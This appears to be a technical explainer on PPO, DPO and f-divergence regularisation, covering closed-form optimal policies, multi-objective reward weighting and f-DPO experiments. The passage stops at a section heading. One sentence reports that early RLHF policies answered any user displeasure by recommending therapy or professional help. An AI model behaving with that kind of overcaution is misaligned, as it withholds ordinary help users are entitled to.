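# PPO, DPO and multiple objectives: the shared f-divergence formula, where it falls short, and what can be guaranteed

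## What do PPO and DPO optimise, and what changes with several objectives?

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjust a language model to human judgements about its responses. Developers apply them late in training, once the model can already produce fluent text and, usually, follow instructions. In their standard form, both methods train the model to give responses that score highly on a single measure of quality while staying fairly close to its starting point. But people want more than one quality from a language model, and they don't all want the same mix. This raises two questions. How much does a user lose if the single measure doesn't match what that user cares about? And can developers train one model per quality and combine them with little extra computation, without losing much?

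### The objective, on one prompt

Suppose someone gives a language model the prompt x, "I've had a headache since Tuesday. What can I take for it?" The model assigns a probability to every possible response y and then draws one. We call the model a *policy* and write π(y|x) for the probability of response y given prompt x. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose only three responses exist. Response A names a common painkiller and a dose. Response B gives the same information and adds who should avoid the drug and when a headache needs a doctor. Response C only says to see a doctor.

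The *reference policy*, π_ref, is the model before preference training. In an invented example, it gives responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. A *reward* is a number that rates how good a response is. If the reward measures helpfulness, it might be 3 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C. The average reward under π_ref is then 1.2, and a policy that maximised only this average would give A every time.

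Pushing the reward as high as it will go is risky, because the reward is usually the output of another neural network, and that network is only reliable on text like the text in its own training data. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model. They wanted the penalty to keep the outputs varied, to hold the policy in the range where the reward means something, and to keep the text coherent, since in some of their tasks the human judges were rating only style. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

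KL(π‖π_ref) = sum over y of π(y|x) × log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π puts weight on responses that π_ref rarely gives. The quantity to maximise, the *regularised objective*, is

average reward − β × KL(π‖π_ref)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose training moves the probabilities of A, B and C to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The average reward rises from 1.2 to 2.3, and the divergence comes to about 0.41. With β = 1 the new policy scores 1.89, which beats the 1.2 that π_ref gets for staying put. With β = 3 it scores 1.06, and the move wasn't worth making.

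Some developers set β very low. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic used 0.001. Their divergences typically stayed below 100, so the penalty reduced the reward by less than 0.1, and they suspected it was unnecessary.

### From human comparisons to a trained policy

People are bad at scoring text on an absolute scale. Ziegler and colleagues saw this in early experiments, so they asked their labelers to pick the best of several responses instead. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard procedure for training a policy from such choices.

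*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, which gave the reference policy. The contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and the researchers fitted a *reward model* to the rankings. They then used PPO to increase the policy's reward-model score minus the KL penalty. The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

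Fitting the reward model takes an assumption about how rewards turn into choices. The usual one is the *Bradley–Terry model*, an old formula for paired comparisons:

probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ = σ(reward of y₁ − reward of y₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A reward gap of zero gives a probability of 50%, the gap of 1 between A and B gives 73%, and the gap of 3 between A and C gives 95%. The researchers look for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. DPO depends on the fact that only the gaps affect the predicted choices, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to the headache prompt changes none of them.

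PPO is a general reinforcement learning algorithm that doesn't depend on human preferences. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. In each round, PPO samples actions from the current policy, estimates how much better or worse each one turned out than expected, and makes the better ones more probable. It uses *clipping* to discourage overly large changes based on a single batch. PPO tracks the ratio of an action's new probability to its probability at the start of the round. Once an improvement has pushed that ratio outside a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2, PPO stops rewarding any further push. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without clipping or any other restraint.

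RLHF with PPO therefore limits changes to the policy in two ways, which are easy to confuse. Clipping compares the policy with its version at the start of the current round, so the policy can still change a lot over many rounds. The KL penalty compares the policy with π_ref throughout training. Only the penalty is part of the objective. Clipping is a way to optimise that objective safely, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still describes PPO as limiting how much the policy can change in a single update.

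*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists several algorithms that can replace PPO, among them RLOO and GRPO, which drop the extra network that PPO needs for judging whether an action beat expectations. If a developer swaps PPO for one of these and keeps the reward and the penalty, the best possible policy stays the same. So when people talk about "what PPO optimises", they mean, or should mean, the regularised objective, though a given PPO run may not reach its maximum.

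### DPO drops the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, kept this objective and got rid of both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their starting point is that the best policy for any reward has a closed formula, which one can turn round to express the reward through the policy: it equals β × log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley–Terry only looks at the gap between two responses to the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What remains is a prediction about human choices that contains nothing except probabilities from the two policies. For a comparison in which a person preferred y_w (the winner) to y_l (the loser), the DPO loss is

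−log σ( β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

and training minimises its average over a dataset of comparisons.

In the headache example, training raised the probability of response A from 0.2 to 0.5, a ratio of 2.5, and lowered that of response C from 0.5 to 0.1, a ratio of 0.2. With β = 1, these ratios predict that people pick A over C about 93% of the time. If people's real choices follow the rewards above, the true figure is 95%, and minimising the loss will push the two ratios a little further apart. DPO needs no separate reward model because it estimates the reward of each response from how far the policy has moved from π_ref on that response. Each update raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, and it gives the most weight to pairs whose ratios are currently in the wrong order.

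Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters and found it at least as good as PPO-based RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. Like PPO-based RLHF, DPO uses a single reward. In DPO that reward is implicit, but everyone who supplied comparisons still contributed to it.

### Several rewards and a weighting

The rewards so far measured only helpfulness. Suppose a second reward, for harmlessness, gives A, B and C the scores 0, 2 and 3. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) covers the general case of M rewards, R_1 to R_M. Each user has a *weighting* w, a list of M non-negative numbers that sum to one and represent how much the user cares about each objective. The user's *weighted reward*, w_1 R_1 + … + w_M R_M, replaces the single reward in the regularised objective, and the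 penalty stays the same.

| Response | Helpfulness (R_1) | Harmlessness (R_2) | Weighted, w = (0.9, 0.1) | Weighted, w = (0.5, 0.5) | Weighted, w = (0.1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: drug and dose | 3 | 0 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| B: drug, dose and warnings | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| C: see a doctor | 0 | 3 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Each of the three responses is the best choice for somebody. Switching from one to another always improves one objective and worsens the other. Such outcomes make up the *Pareto front*, the set in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. A fourth response that scored 1 on both objectives would not be on the front, because B scores higher on both. The same definition applies to whole policies if we compare their average rewards. Choosing the best point on the front requires a weighting of the objectives.

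Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict in practice. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), annotators judged the two separately. In its example of a user asking how to become a serial killer, the full answer ranks first for helpfulness and the refusal ranks first for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues also collected separate comparisons for each quality, and found that a reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance on the other. Earlier in that project, many of their policies answered any expression of displeasure as in response C, by recommending therapy or professional help.

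One remedy is to fit a single reward model to a mix of both kinds of comparison. Bai and colleagues report that this works, and that it works better as models grow (their largest had 52 billion parameters). The newest evidence, from *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, is less encouraging. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 reward models on helpfulness data, harmlessness data or both. Of the test items that at least one of the two specialists (the models trained on only one kind of data) got right, the mixed models got only 57% right on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. This comparison is harsh because when the two specialists rank a pair of responses in opposite ways, one of them must be right, so they always get credit for that pair. The models were also small, from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families, and Bai and colleagues' results suggest that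 mixing works least well in small models.

Even a perfect mixed reward model would cover only one weighting of the objectives. A developer who wants to serve every weighting in steps of 0.1 needs 11 training runs for two objectives and 66 for three. Researchers are therefore interested in training one *specialised model* per objective and combining them afterwards, either by averaging their parameters or by *multi-objective decoding*, which combines their output probabilities during generation.

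### Three meanings of "suboptimal under multiple objectives"

A policy can be suboptimal only relative to some objective. Its *regret* is how far it falls short of the best achievable value of a stated regularised objective. People who call PPO and DPO suboptimal under multiple objectives may mean any of three different shortfalls.

They may mean that someone trained a model for one reward and a user with another weighting has to use it. For example, the policy above was trained on helpfulness alone. For the user with weighting (0.1, 0.9), this training lowered the average weighted reward from 2.01 under the reference policy to 1.22. Training more thoroughly would lower it further, to about 1.04 under the best possible policy for helpfulness with β = 1. Similarly, for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues told their labelers to prioritise helpfulness when producing the training data, but truthfulness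 and harmlessness in the final evaluations.

They may also mean that the developer pooled people who disagree. If half the annotators always choose A over C and the other half always choose C over A, the fitted reward gives A and C the same score, although no annotator is indifferent between them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that standard preference learning combines such hidden differences according to the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the others. It is hard to tell from agreement rates how much annotators' values really differ, because some of the disagreement is noise. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, but Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another on the best of four responses only about 60% of the time, even though they had a shared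 understanding of the task.

The suboptimality theorem of Shi and colleagues concerns parameter averaging, a shortcut for combining specialised models that are each already optimal for their own reward. They proved that for KL divergence, and for most other divergences of the same family, there are cases in which no weighted average of the models' parameters yields the best policy for the user's weighting of the rewards. Readers could mistake this for a theorem about PPO and DPO, because the abstract says that existing methods optimise a single reward and then speaks of showing why "existing approaches can be sub-optimal". However, the loss in the theorem comes from averaging the models, not from using PPO or DPO to train them.

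## Which formula do PPO, DPO and their variants share?

For every reward, a single policy maximises the KL-regularised objective. Its formula multiplies the reference policy's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the response's reward. PPO approaches this policy by trial and error, while DPO uses the formula in reverse to express the reward in terms of the policy. Some variants of both methods replace the KL divergence with another measure of closeness to the reference policy. For most of the measures in use, only one function in the formula changes.

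### Solving the KL case

Fix one prompt and leave it out of the notation. A policy is then a list of probabilities π(y), one for each response, and the task is to choose them so as to maximise

sum over y of [ π(y) R(y) − β π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) ]

The probabilities must add up to one, so a response can gain probability only if others lose it. The standard way to handle such a condition is with a *Lagrange multiplier*, a number λ. We subtract λ × (sum of π(y) − 1) from the objective and then maximise without the condition. For one particular value of λ, the probabilities at the maximum add up to one, and they then solve the original problem too.

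At a maximum, the derivative of this priced objective with respect to each π(y) is zero:

R(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − β − λ = 0

The β on its own appears because the derivative of π log π is log π + 1. Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β) × exp(−1 − λ/β)

The last factor is the same for every response, so its only job is to make the total come to one. Write S for the sum over all responses of π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β). The best policy is then

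π⋆(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / S

In the headache example, the helpfulness rewards of A, B and C are 3, 2 and 0. With β = 1, their exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4 and 1. Multiplying these by the reference probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 gives 4.02, 2.22 and 0.50, and dividing by their sum, S = 6.73, gives the best policy: 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07. With β = 3, the best policy is 0.33, 0.36 and 0.31, which is much closer to the reference. It scores 1.46 and the reference scores 1.2, so a small move away from the reference improves the score even under the heavier penalty.

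An identity from Rafailov and colleagues' DPO paper, which Shi and colleagues reuse, gives the score of every other policy as well:

regularised objective of π = β log S − β KL(π‖π⋆)

Since KL is never negative, no policy can score more than β log S. A policy's regret is β times its KL divergence from the best policy, π⋆. In the example with β = 1, log S is 1.907. The policy with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 has a divergence of 0.019 from π⋆, so it scores 1.907 − 0.019 ≈ 1.89.

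### Reading the reward back

Taking logarithms turns the formula round:

R(y) = β log(π⋆(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log S

For response A the ratio of the two probabilities is 2.98, whose logarithm is 1.093. Adding 1.907 returns the reward of 3.

The awkward part is S, because for a real language model the sum runs over every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words and pieces of words), there are about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens each, and no computer can add up that many terms. DPO never has to compute it, because S drops out of the gap between two rewards:

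R(y_w) − R(y_l) = β log(π⋆(y_w) / π_ref(y_w)) + β log S − β log(π⋆(y_l) / π_ref(y_l)) − β log S

In the example, the log-ratios of A and C are 1.093 and −1.907, so the gap between them is 3, as expected. The DPO loss applies σ to this gap, computed with the policy being trained instead of π⋆. If the log-ratios came from two different prompts, the gap would also include the difference between their values of log S.

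A policy therefore fixes its reward up to a constant for each prompt. Conversely, any policy that gives every response a positive probability is the best policy for some reward, namely β log(π/π_ref). Shi and colleagues rely on this to extend their method to models trained on example answers without an explicit reward. They treat such training as if it had maximised an unstated reward under a KL penalty. Such a reward always exists, but it may not match what anyone wanted.

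### Other measures of closeness

An *f-divergence* compares the two policies response by response through the ratio u = π(y)/π_ref(y):

D_f(π‖π_ref) = sum over y of π_ref(y) f(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The *generator* f is a convex (upward-curving) function with f(1) = 0. When both policies give a response the same probability, the ratio is one, so the response adds nothing to the divergence. The generator u log u gives KL(π‖π_ref), which researchers call *reverse KL* when distinguishing it from *forward KL*, KL(π_ref‖π). Forward KL has the generator −log u.

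Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, extended DPO to this family under the name f-DPO. They wanted more varied outputs than reverse KL tends to produce. The derivation follows the same steps as before. When we differentiate π_ref(y) f(π(y)/π_ref(y)) with respect to π(y), the chain rule produces a factor 1/π_ref(y), which cancels the π_ref(y) in front. Only the slope f′ of the generator remains:

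R(y) − β f′(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − λ = 0

If f′ is strictly increasing, it has an inverse function, (f′)⁻¹. Writing Z for λ/β gives the formula and its reverse:

π⋆(y) = π_ref(y) × (f′)⁻¹( R(y)/β − Z )

R(y) = β f′(π⋆(y) / π_ref(y)) + βZ

Shi and colleagues build their theory on these two equations. (Their proof sets Z to λ multiplied by β when it should be λ divided by β, but the error doesn't affect their results.) *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same closed form to analyse training that collects new human comparisons as it goes.

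The term βZ is the same for every response to a prompt, so it drops out of the reward gap, as β log S did. That gives the f-DPO loss for a pair in which a person preferred y_w to y_l:

−log σ( β f′(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β f′(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)) )

For reverse KL, the slope is log u + 1, and the +1 terms also cancel, leaving the ordinary DPO loss. To use another divergence, a developer changes one function in the code and still needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning.

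| Divergence | Generator f(u) | Slope f′(u) | Inverse of the slope, (f′)⁻¹(v) | Barrier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | u log u | log u + 1 | exp(v − 1) | Yes |
| Forward KL | −log u | −1/u | −1/v, for v < 0 | Yes |
| Jensen–Shannon | u log u − (u + 1) log((u + 1)/2) | log(2u/(1 + u)) | exp(v)/(2 − exp(v)), for v < log 2 | Yes |
| α-divergence, 0 < α < 1 | (u^(1−α) − (1 − α)u − α) / (α(α − 1)) | (1 − u^(−α))/α | (1 − αv)^(−1/α), for v < 1/α | Yes |
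| Total variation | half the absolute value of u − 1 | −½ below u = 1, ½ above | none | No |
| Chi-squared | (u − 1)² | 2(u − 1) | 1 + v/2 | No |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each policy with the average of the two. The α-divergences range from reverse KL at α = 0 to forward KL at α = 1. At these two ends, the slopes of their generators differ from the KL slopes in the table by a constant. This makes no difference, because adding a multiple of u − 1 to a generator leaves the divergence unchanged (the average of u under π_ref is always one), and Z absorbs the change in slope.

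The α generator in the table comes from Wang and colleagues. Shi and colleagues write the denominator as α(1 − α), which reverses the sign of the whole function. This must be a misprint, because they give the same slope as Wang and colleagues, and that slope doesn't match the reversed function. The reversed function is also concave, so it would reward a policy for moving away from the reference. With α = 0.5 and u = 4, it equals −2, while the correct generator equals 2.

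### Why the normaliser belongs inside

The normaliser Z comes from λ, the multiplier on the constraint that the probabilities sum to one. Because λ is the same for every response, the formula subtracts the same Z from each reward before applying (f′)⁻¹ to get a ratio. Raising Z therefore lowers every ratio. When the number of responses is finite, the total probability falls steadily as Z rises and equals one at a single value of Z. Shi and colleagues find that value by bisection, starting with an interval that contains it and repeatedly keeping the half in which the total crosses one.

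Take forward KL in the headache example, again with β = 1. The inverse slope is −1/v, so each ratio is 1/(Z − R), and the condition on Z is

0.2/(Z − 3) + 0.3/(Z − 2) + 0.5/Z = 1

Z has to exceed 3, or response A would get a negative probability. At Z = 4 the probabilities add up to only 0.475. They add up to 1 at Z ≈ 3.32, and the best policy is then 0.62, 0.23 and 0.15. The values of −1/u for the three responses are −0.32, −1.32 and −3.32, and adding Z to each recovers the rewards.

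Wang and colleagues first print a different formula, with the normaliser outside the inverse:

π⋆(y) = (1/Z) × π_ref(y) × (f′)⁻¹( R(y)/β )

The two formulas agree only for reverse KL. In that case the inverse slope is an exponential, and subtracting a constant inside an exponential is the same as dividing by another constant outside it. No other kind of function has this property for every constant.

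The outside version fails on the headache example under forward KL. It gives ratios proportional to −1/3 for A and −1/2 for B, and it divides by zero for C. Subtracting 4 from every reward makes all the rewards negative and gives a proper policy, with probabilities of 0.42, 0.32 and 0.26 for A, B and C. Subtracting 10 instead gives 0.25, 0.32 and 0.43. Yet adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best, and Wu and colleagues point out that this holds for general f-divergences as well as KL. When Z is inside the inverse, it shifts by the same amount as the rewards, so the policy stays the same.

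The misplaced normaliser also made f-DPO look harder than it is. Solving the outside formula for the reward gives β f′(Z × π⋆/π_ref), and for any divergence except KL, this Z doesn't cancel from a reward gap. Wang and colleagues call this "discouraging", since estimating Z takes several samples and the estimate can be noisy. They then return to the multipliers and get an added constant instead, which does cancel. Their theorem and loss rest on this second derivation, so the faulty formula doesn't invalidate f-DPO. However, *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models with Human Preferences*, Wang's (2025) doctoral dissertation, repeats the formula, and anyone who used it to compute the best policy would get the wrong answer.

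### What a barrier does

The derivation so far has ignored the requirement that probabilities can't be negative. The reverse KL formula always meets it, because an exponential is always positive, but the chi-squared formula can give negative values. With β = 1, the chi-squared formula gives A, B and C valid probabilities of 0.38, 0.42 and 0.20, but with β = 0.5 it gives 0.56, 0.54 and −0.10.

The *Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions* extend Lagrange's method to requirements of this kind. They add a second multiplier μ(y) for each response, which is never negative:

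R(y) − β f′(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − λ + μ(y) = 0, with μ(y) × π(y) = 0

The second equation, called complementary slackness, means that μ(y) can be nonzero only where the probability is exactly zero. For chi-squared with β = 0.5, the conditions give a best policy of 0.52, 0.48 and 0, with μ = 0.4 for response C.

Because this policy gives C zero probability, C's true reward can't be recovered from it. Computing the rewards from the policy gives the correct values for A and B, 3 and 2, but gives 0.4 for C, whose true reward is 0. If C's reward were −100, the best policy would be the same and only μ(C) would change. DPO can't correct for this, because μ(y) varies between responses and so doesn't cancel when one reward is subtracted from another.

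A *barrier function*, a generator whose slope has no finite value at zero, rules this out. The first KKT equation requires a finite slope, so it can't hold at a response with zero probability. Every probability is therefore positive, complementary slackness makes every μ(y) zero, and the simple formula is exact. Wang and colleagues prove their theorem this way, also assuming that π_ref gives every response a positive probability. A language model does so unless its less likely tokens are cut off.

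We can reach the same conclusion by considering small changes. Suppose a policy gives some response zero probability, and we move a small amount of probability to it from a common response. This lowers the expected reward by at most a fixed amount per unit of probability moved. Under a barrier, though, the reduction in the penalty per unit grows without limit as the amount moved shrinks to zero. So a small enough move always improves the objective, however bad the response is.

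A barrier needs the penalty to have an infinite slope at zero, but the penalty itself can be finite there. Reverse KL is a barrier even though its penalty for dropping a response altogether is finite, since u log u tends to zero as u does. A barrier can still let bad responses become extremely rare. With β = 1, a reward of −100 multiplies a response's reference probability by about 10^−44 before normalisation. Nobody will ever see that response, but in exact arithmetic its reward is still recoverable from the policy.

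Total variation fails more completely than chi-squared. Its slope takes only two values, so it has no inverse. Moving probability from one response to another carries a penalty of β per unit, however much has already moved, so the best policy moves all of a response's probability or none of it. In the headache example with β = 2, moving probability from C to A gains 3 per unit, which exceeds the penalty of 2, so all of it moves. Moving probability from B to A gains only 1, so none of it moves. The best policy is therefore 0.7, 0.3 and 0. From this policy we can tell that C's reward is at least 2 below A's, but not how far below.

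A developer who wants the chi-squared penalty on large ratios can add KL to it. Wu and colleagues list the generator u log u + (u − 1)², whose slope is log u + 2u − 1. The logarithm dominates near zero, which makes the sum a barrier, and the 2u term dominates at large ratios. With a barrier, a single model's reward can be recovered from the model. The barrier matters more when combining models, because Shi and colleagues prove that without one, no method that uses only the specialised models has a general guarantee.

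Shi and colleagues state their positive results for *strong-barrier functions*, which are barriers that are continuously differentiable and strongly convex on all positive numbers. Strong convexity means that the slope rises everywhere at or above some fixed positive rate. Read literally, this definition excludes every barrier in the table, including reverse KL, the divergence that PPO and DPO use. The slope of reverse KL's barrier, u log u, rises at the rate 1/u, which falls towards zero as u grows. The sum of chi-squared and KL does qualify, because its slope rises at a rate of at least 2.

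The proofs need only a weaker condition, that f′ is continuous and strictly increasing, so that it has an inverse and the total probability falls smoothly as Z rises. All four barriers in the table satisfy this. With finitely many responses, the stricter condition is also harmless if we apply it only to ratios that can occur. A ratio can't exceed 1/π_ref(y), which is at most 5 in the headache example, and on a bounded range the slope of u log u rises at no less than a fixed positive rate.

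### The Legendre transform

The two formulas, from reward to policy and from policy to reward, are an instance of a general construction in convex analysis. Let V(R) be the best achievable value of the regularised objective when the reward is R:

V(R) = maximum over π of [ average of R under π − β D_f(π‖π_ref) ]

V is the *Legendre transform* of the penalty β D_f, also known as its convex conjugate. For reverse KL, V(R) is β log S.

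V is a convex function of the reward. For a fixed policy, the score changes along a straight line as the rewards vary. V is the highest of these lines at each point, and the maximum of a set of straight lines is convex. So under a shared penalty, the best value for a weighted reward can never exceed the same weighted average of the separate best values. In the headache example with β = 1, the best achievable value is 1.91 for helpfulness alone and 2.52 for harmlessness alone, an average of 2.21. For an even weighting of the two rewards, it is only 1.68.

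The gradient of V with respect to the rewards is the best policy. Suppose the reward of response B rises from 2 to 2.01. The old best policy gives B a probability of 0.33, so that policy's score rises by 0.0033. Adjusting the policy to the new reward adds a negligible amount, because small changes near a maximum barely affect the score. V therefore rises by about 0.0033, and its derivative with respect to B's reward is B's probability. The reverse formula also comes from a gradient, since differentiating the penalty β D_f with respect to π(y) gives β f′(π(y)/π_ref(y)), which is the reward up to the usual constant.

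The softmax function, which language models use to turn next-token scores into probabilities, is a special case. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) describes it as the distribution that maximises expected score minus a penalty, with negative Shannon entropy as the penalty. The maximum is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the scores. If π_ref gives every response the same probability, KL differs from negative entropy only by a constant, and π⋆ is the softmax of R/β.

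A policy's regret, the gap between V(R) and the policy's score, is a *Fenchel–Young loss*, which measures how well a distribution fits a set of scores. *Learning with Fenchel-Young Losses* (2019) uses the same construction to derive the logistic loss, a standard loss for training classifiers. A lemma in *Probability Distribution Learning and Its Application in Deep Learning* (2024) gives the general properties. The loss is never negative, and with a strictly convex penalty it is zero only at the best policy. It is convex in the scores, and its gradient with respect to them is the best distribution minus the one being evaluated.

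If a policy stays fixed, its regret grows when the reward rises for a response to which it gives too little probability. The policy with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 gives A about 0.1 less probability than the best policy does, so each small increase in A's reward raises the policy's regret by about a tenth of that increase.

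## What does the choice of divergence change?

The divergence determines how much a response's probability changes with its reward. In the closed form, the ratio u = π⋆(y)/π_ref(y) equals (f′)⁻¹(R(y)/β − Z). With Z held fixed, u increases with the reward at the rate 1/(β f″(u)). For reverse KL, f″(u) is 1/u, so the rate is u/β, and each extra unit of reward multiplies the ratio by the same factor. For forward KL the rate is u²/β, so the ratio changes more slowly than under reverse KL when it is below one and faster when it is above one.

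### From the slope to the policy

Comparing divergences at the same β is unfair because they differ in strength. For small departures from the reference, the penalty is roughly β f″(1)/2 times the average of (u − 1)². Near the reference, Jensen–Shannon is half as strong as either KL, and (u − 1)²/2 + u log u is twice as strong. The table adjusts β to equalize these strengths. Its third column uses the headache rewards for helpfulness, with strength matched to KL at β = 1. The last column matches KL at β = 0.1 and uses a different case, in which a response with a reference probability of one in a million has a reward of 1 and every other response has a reward of 0.

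| Divergence | Rate at which u rises with reward, times β | Best policy for A, B and C | Probability of the one-in-a-million response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | u | 0.60, 0.33, 0.07 | 2.2% |
| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | u^1.5 | 0.62, 0.26, 0.12 | 96% |
| Forward KL | u² | 0.62, 0.23, 0.15 | 90% |
| Jensen–Shannon | u(1 + u) | 0.64, 0.26, 0.10 | 99% |
| Chi-squared plus KL | u/(1 + u) | 0.54, 0.41, 0.05 | 0.002% |

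Forward KL leaves the worst response, C, with twice the probability that reverse KL does, which can be a drawback. If C's reward were −100, a policy trained with reverse KL would practically never produce C, but one trained with forward KL and β = 1 would still produce it about once in 200 draws. Jensen–Shannon resembles reverse KL at small ratios and forward KL at large ones.

The last column depends on the slope f′ at very large ratios. Under forward KL, f′ is −1/u, which never rises above zero, so the penalty for adding more probability to a rare response stays bounded. Forward KL penalises a policy for dropping responses the reference gives, but hardly penalises it for giving new ones. Jensen–Shannon and the α-divergences also have bounded slopes. The slope of reverse KL grows like log u, so with β = 0.1 the rare response would need a reward advantage of about 1.4 to reach an even share.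 Adding chi-squared makes the slope grow in proportion to u, which raises the necessary advantage to tens of thousands. Keeping the rare response this unlikely wastes a good response if its reward of 1 is correct, but protects the policy if the reward model made a mistake.

### Mode-seeking and mass-covering

People usually call reverse KL *mode-seeking* and forward KL *mass-covering*. The names come from fitting a simple distribution to a complicated one. Suppose the target has two separate peaks and the model can only produce one. Minimising reverse KL puts the model's peak on one of the target's peaks, because reverse KL heavily penalises putting probability where the target has almost none. Minimising forward KL stretches the model across both peaks, because forward KL heavily penalises putting almost no probability where the target has some. If the model were flexible enough to match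 the target exactly, minimising either divergence would give the target itself.

In RLHF, however, the penalty also determines the target. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the penalty is weak, or when many answers earn the same reward, the best policy tends to be concentrated under both forward and reverse KL. The closed form shows why. In the headache example with β = 0.1, the best policy gives A 99.99% of the time under reverse KL and 95% under forward KL. Two responses with equal rewards also have equal ratios to the reference under every divergence with an invertible slope, so if the reference gives one correct proof 99 times as often as another, the best policy does too. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore change the objective, and report that their version works with either direction of KL while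 "using either naively fails".

Other papers explain the loss of variety differently. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising expected reward, which the KL penalty only opposes. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to reverse KL when the model can't represent the target, and suggests that forward KL or an α-divergence could in principle avoid the problem. Both explanations can be right, because the first concerns which policy is best and the second how a limited model approximates it.

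### The f-DPO experiments

In 2023, Wang and colleagues tested f-DPO on models that are tiny by today's standards. They first trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. They ran PPO with four penalty strengths, from 0.01 to 0.3, and f-DPO with β = 0.1. At equal divergence from the reference model, f-DPO reached higher rewards than PPO, even though PPO had direct access to the true reward. This was partly because forward KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties vary far more from sample to sample than reverse KL penalties, which made it hard for PPO to estimate the expected reward. Moving the penalty from the reward to the loss helped. The result is therefore partly a comparison of implementations, and it doesn't show that PPO's objective is worse.

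The second experiment trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Accuracy measures agreement with human choices. The researchers measured variety across 25 responses sampled for each test prompt. Self-BLEU measures how much those responses overlap, so a lower score means more variety.

| Divergence | Accuracy | Entropy | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
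| Reverse KL | 67.19% | 12.25 | 0.880 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.80% | 12.31 | 0.878 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.77% | 12.85 | 0.849 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.72% | 12.90 | 0.841 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.42% | 12.98 | 0.839 |
| Forward KL | 54.30% | 13.01 | 0.834 |

Forward KL is only about four points more accurate than coin-flipping, so these results may not show a smooth trade-off between accuracy and variety. A model that had learned nothing from the comparisons would presumably also have kept its variety. The loss function may explain why the model learned so little under forward KL. Suppose β = 0.1, the winner's ratio is still 1 and the loser's has fallen to 0.01. Under reverse KL, the model then predicts a 61% chance that people choose the winner, so the pair can still affect training. Under forward KL, the prediction is already above 99.99%, so the pair has almost no further effect. Jensen–Shannon has the same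 logarithmic slope near zero as reverse KL, which may be why their results are so close.

Wang and colleagues also compared f-DPO with PPO on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, with GPT-4 judging the answers. They found that f-DPO did about as well as PPO and sometimes clearly better.

Wang and colleagues' last experiment concerned *calibration*, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Expected calibration error is the average gap between the two. They proved that the calibration errors of two policies differ by at most the average of 2√(2 KL), with similar bounds for other divergences. Calibration error cannot exceed 1, so the KL bound is uninformative once the divergence reaches 1/8. Even the small move in the headache example has a larger divergence, 0.41. In the experiments, calibration error grew during training under all the divergences, but it grew less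 with a larger β (they tried 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9).

### Divergences in reasoning training

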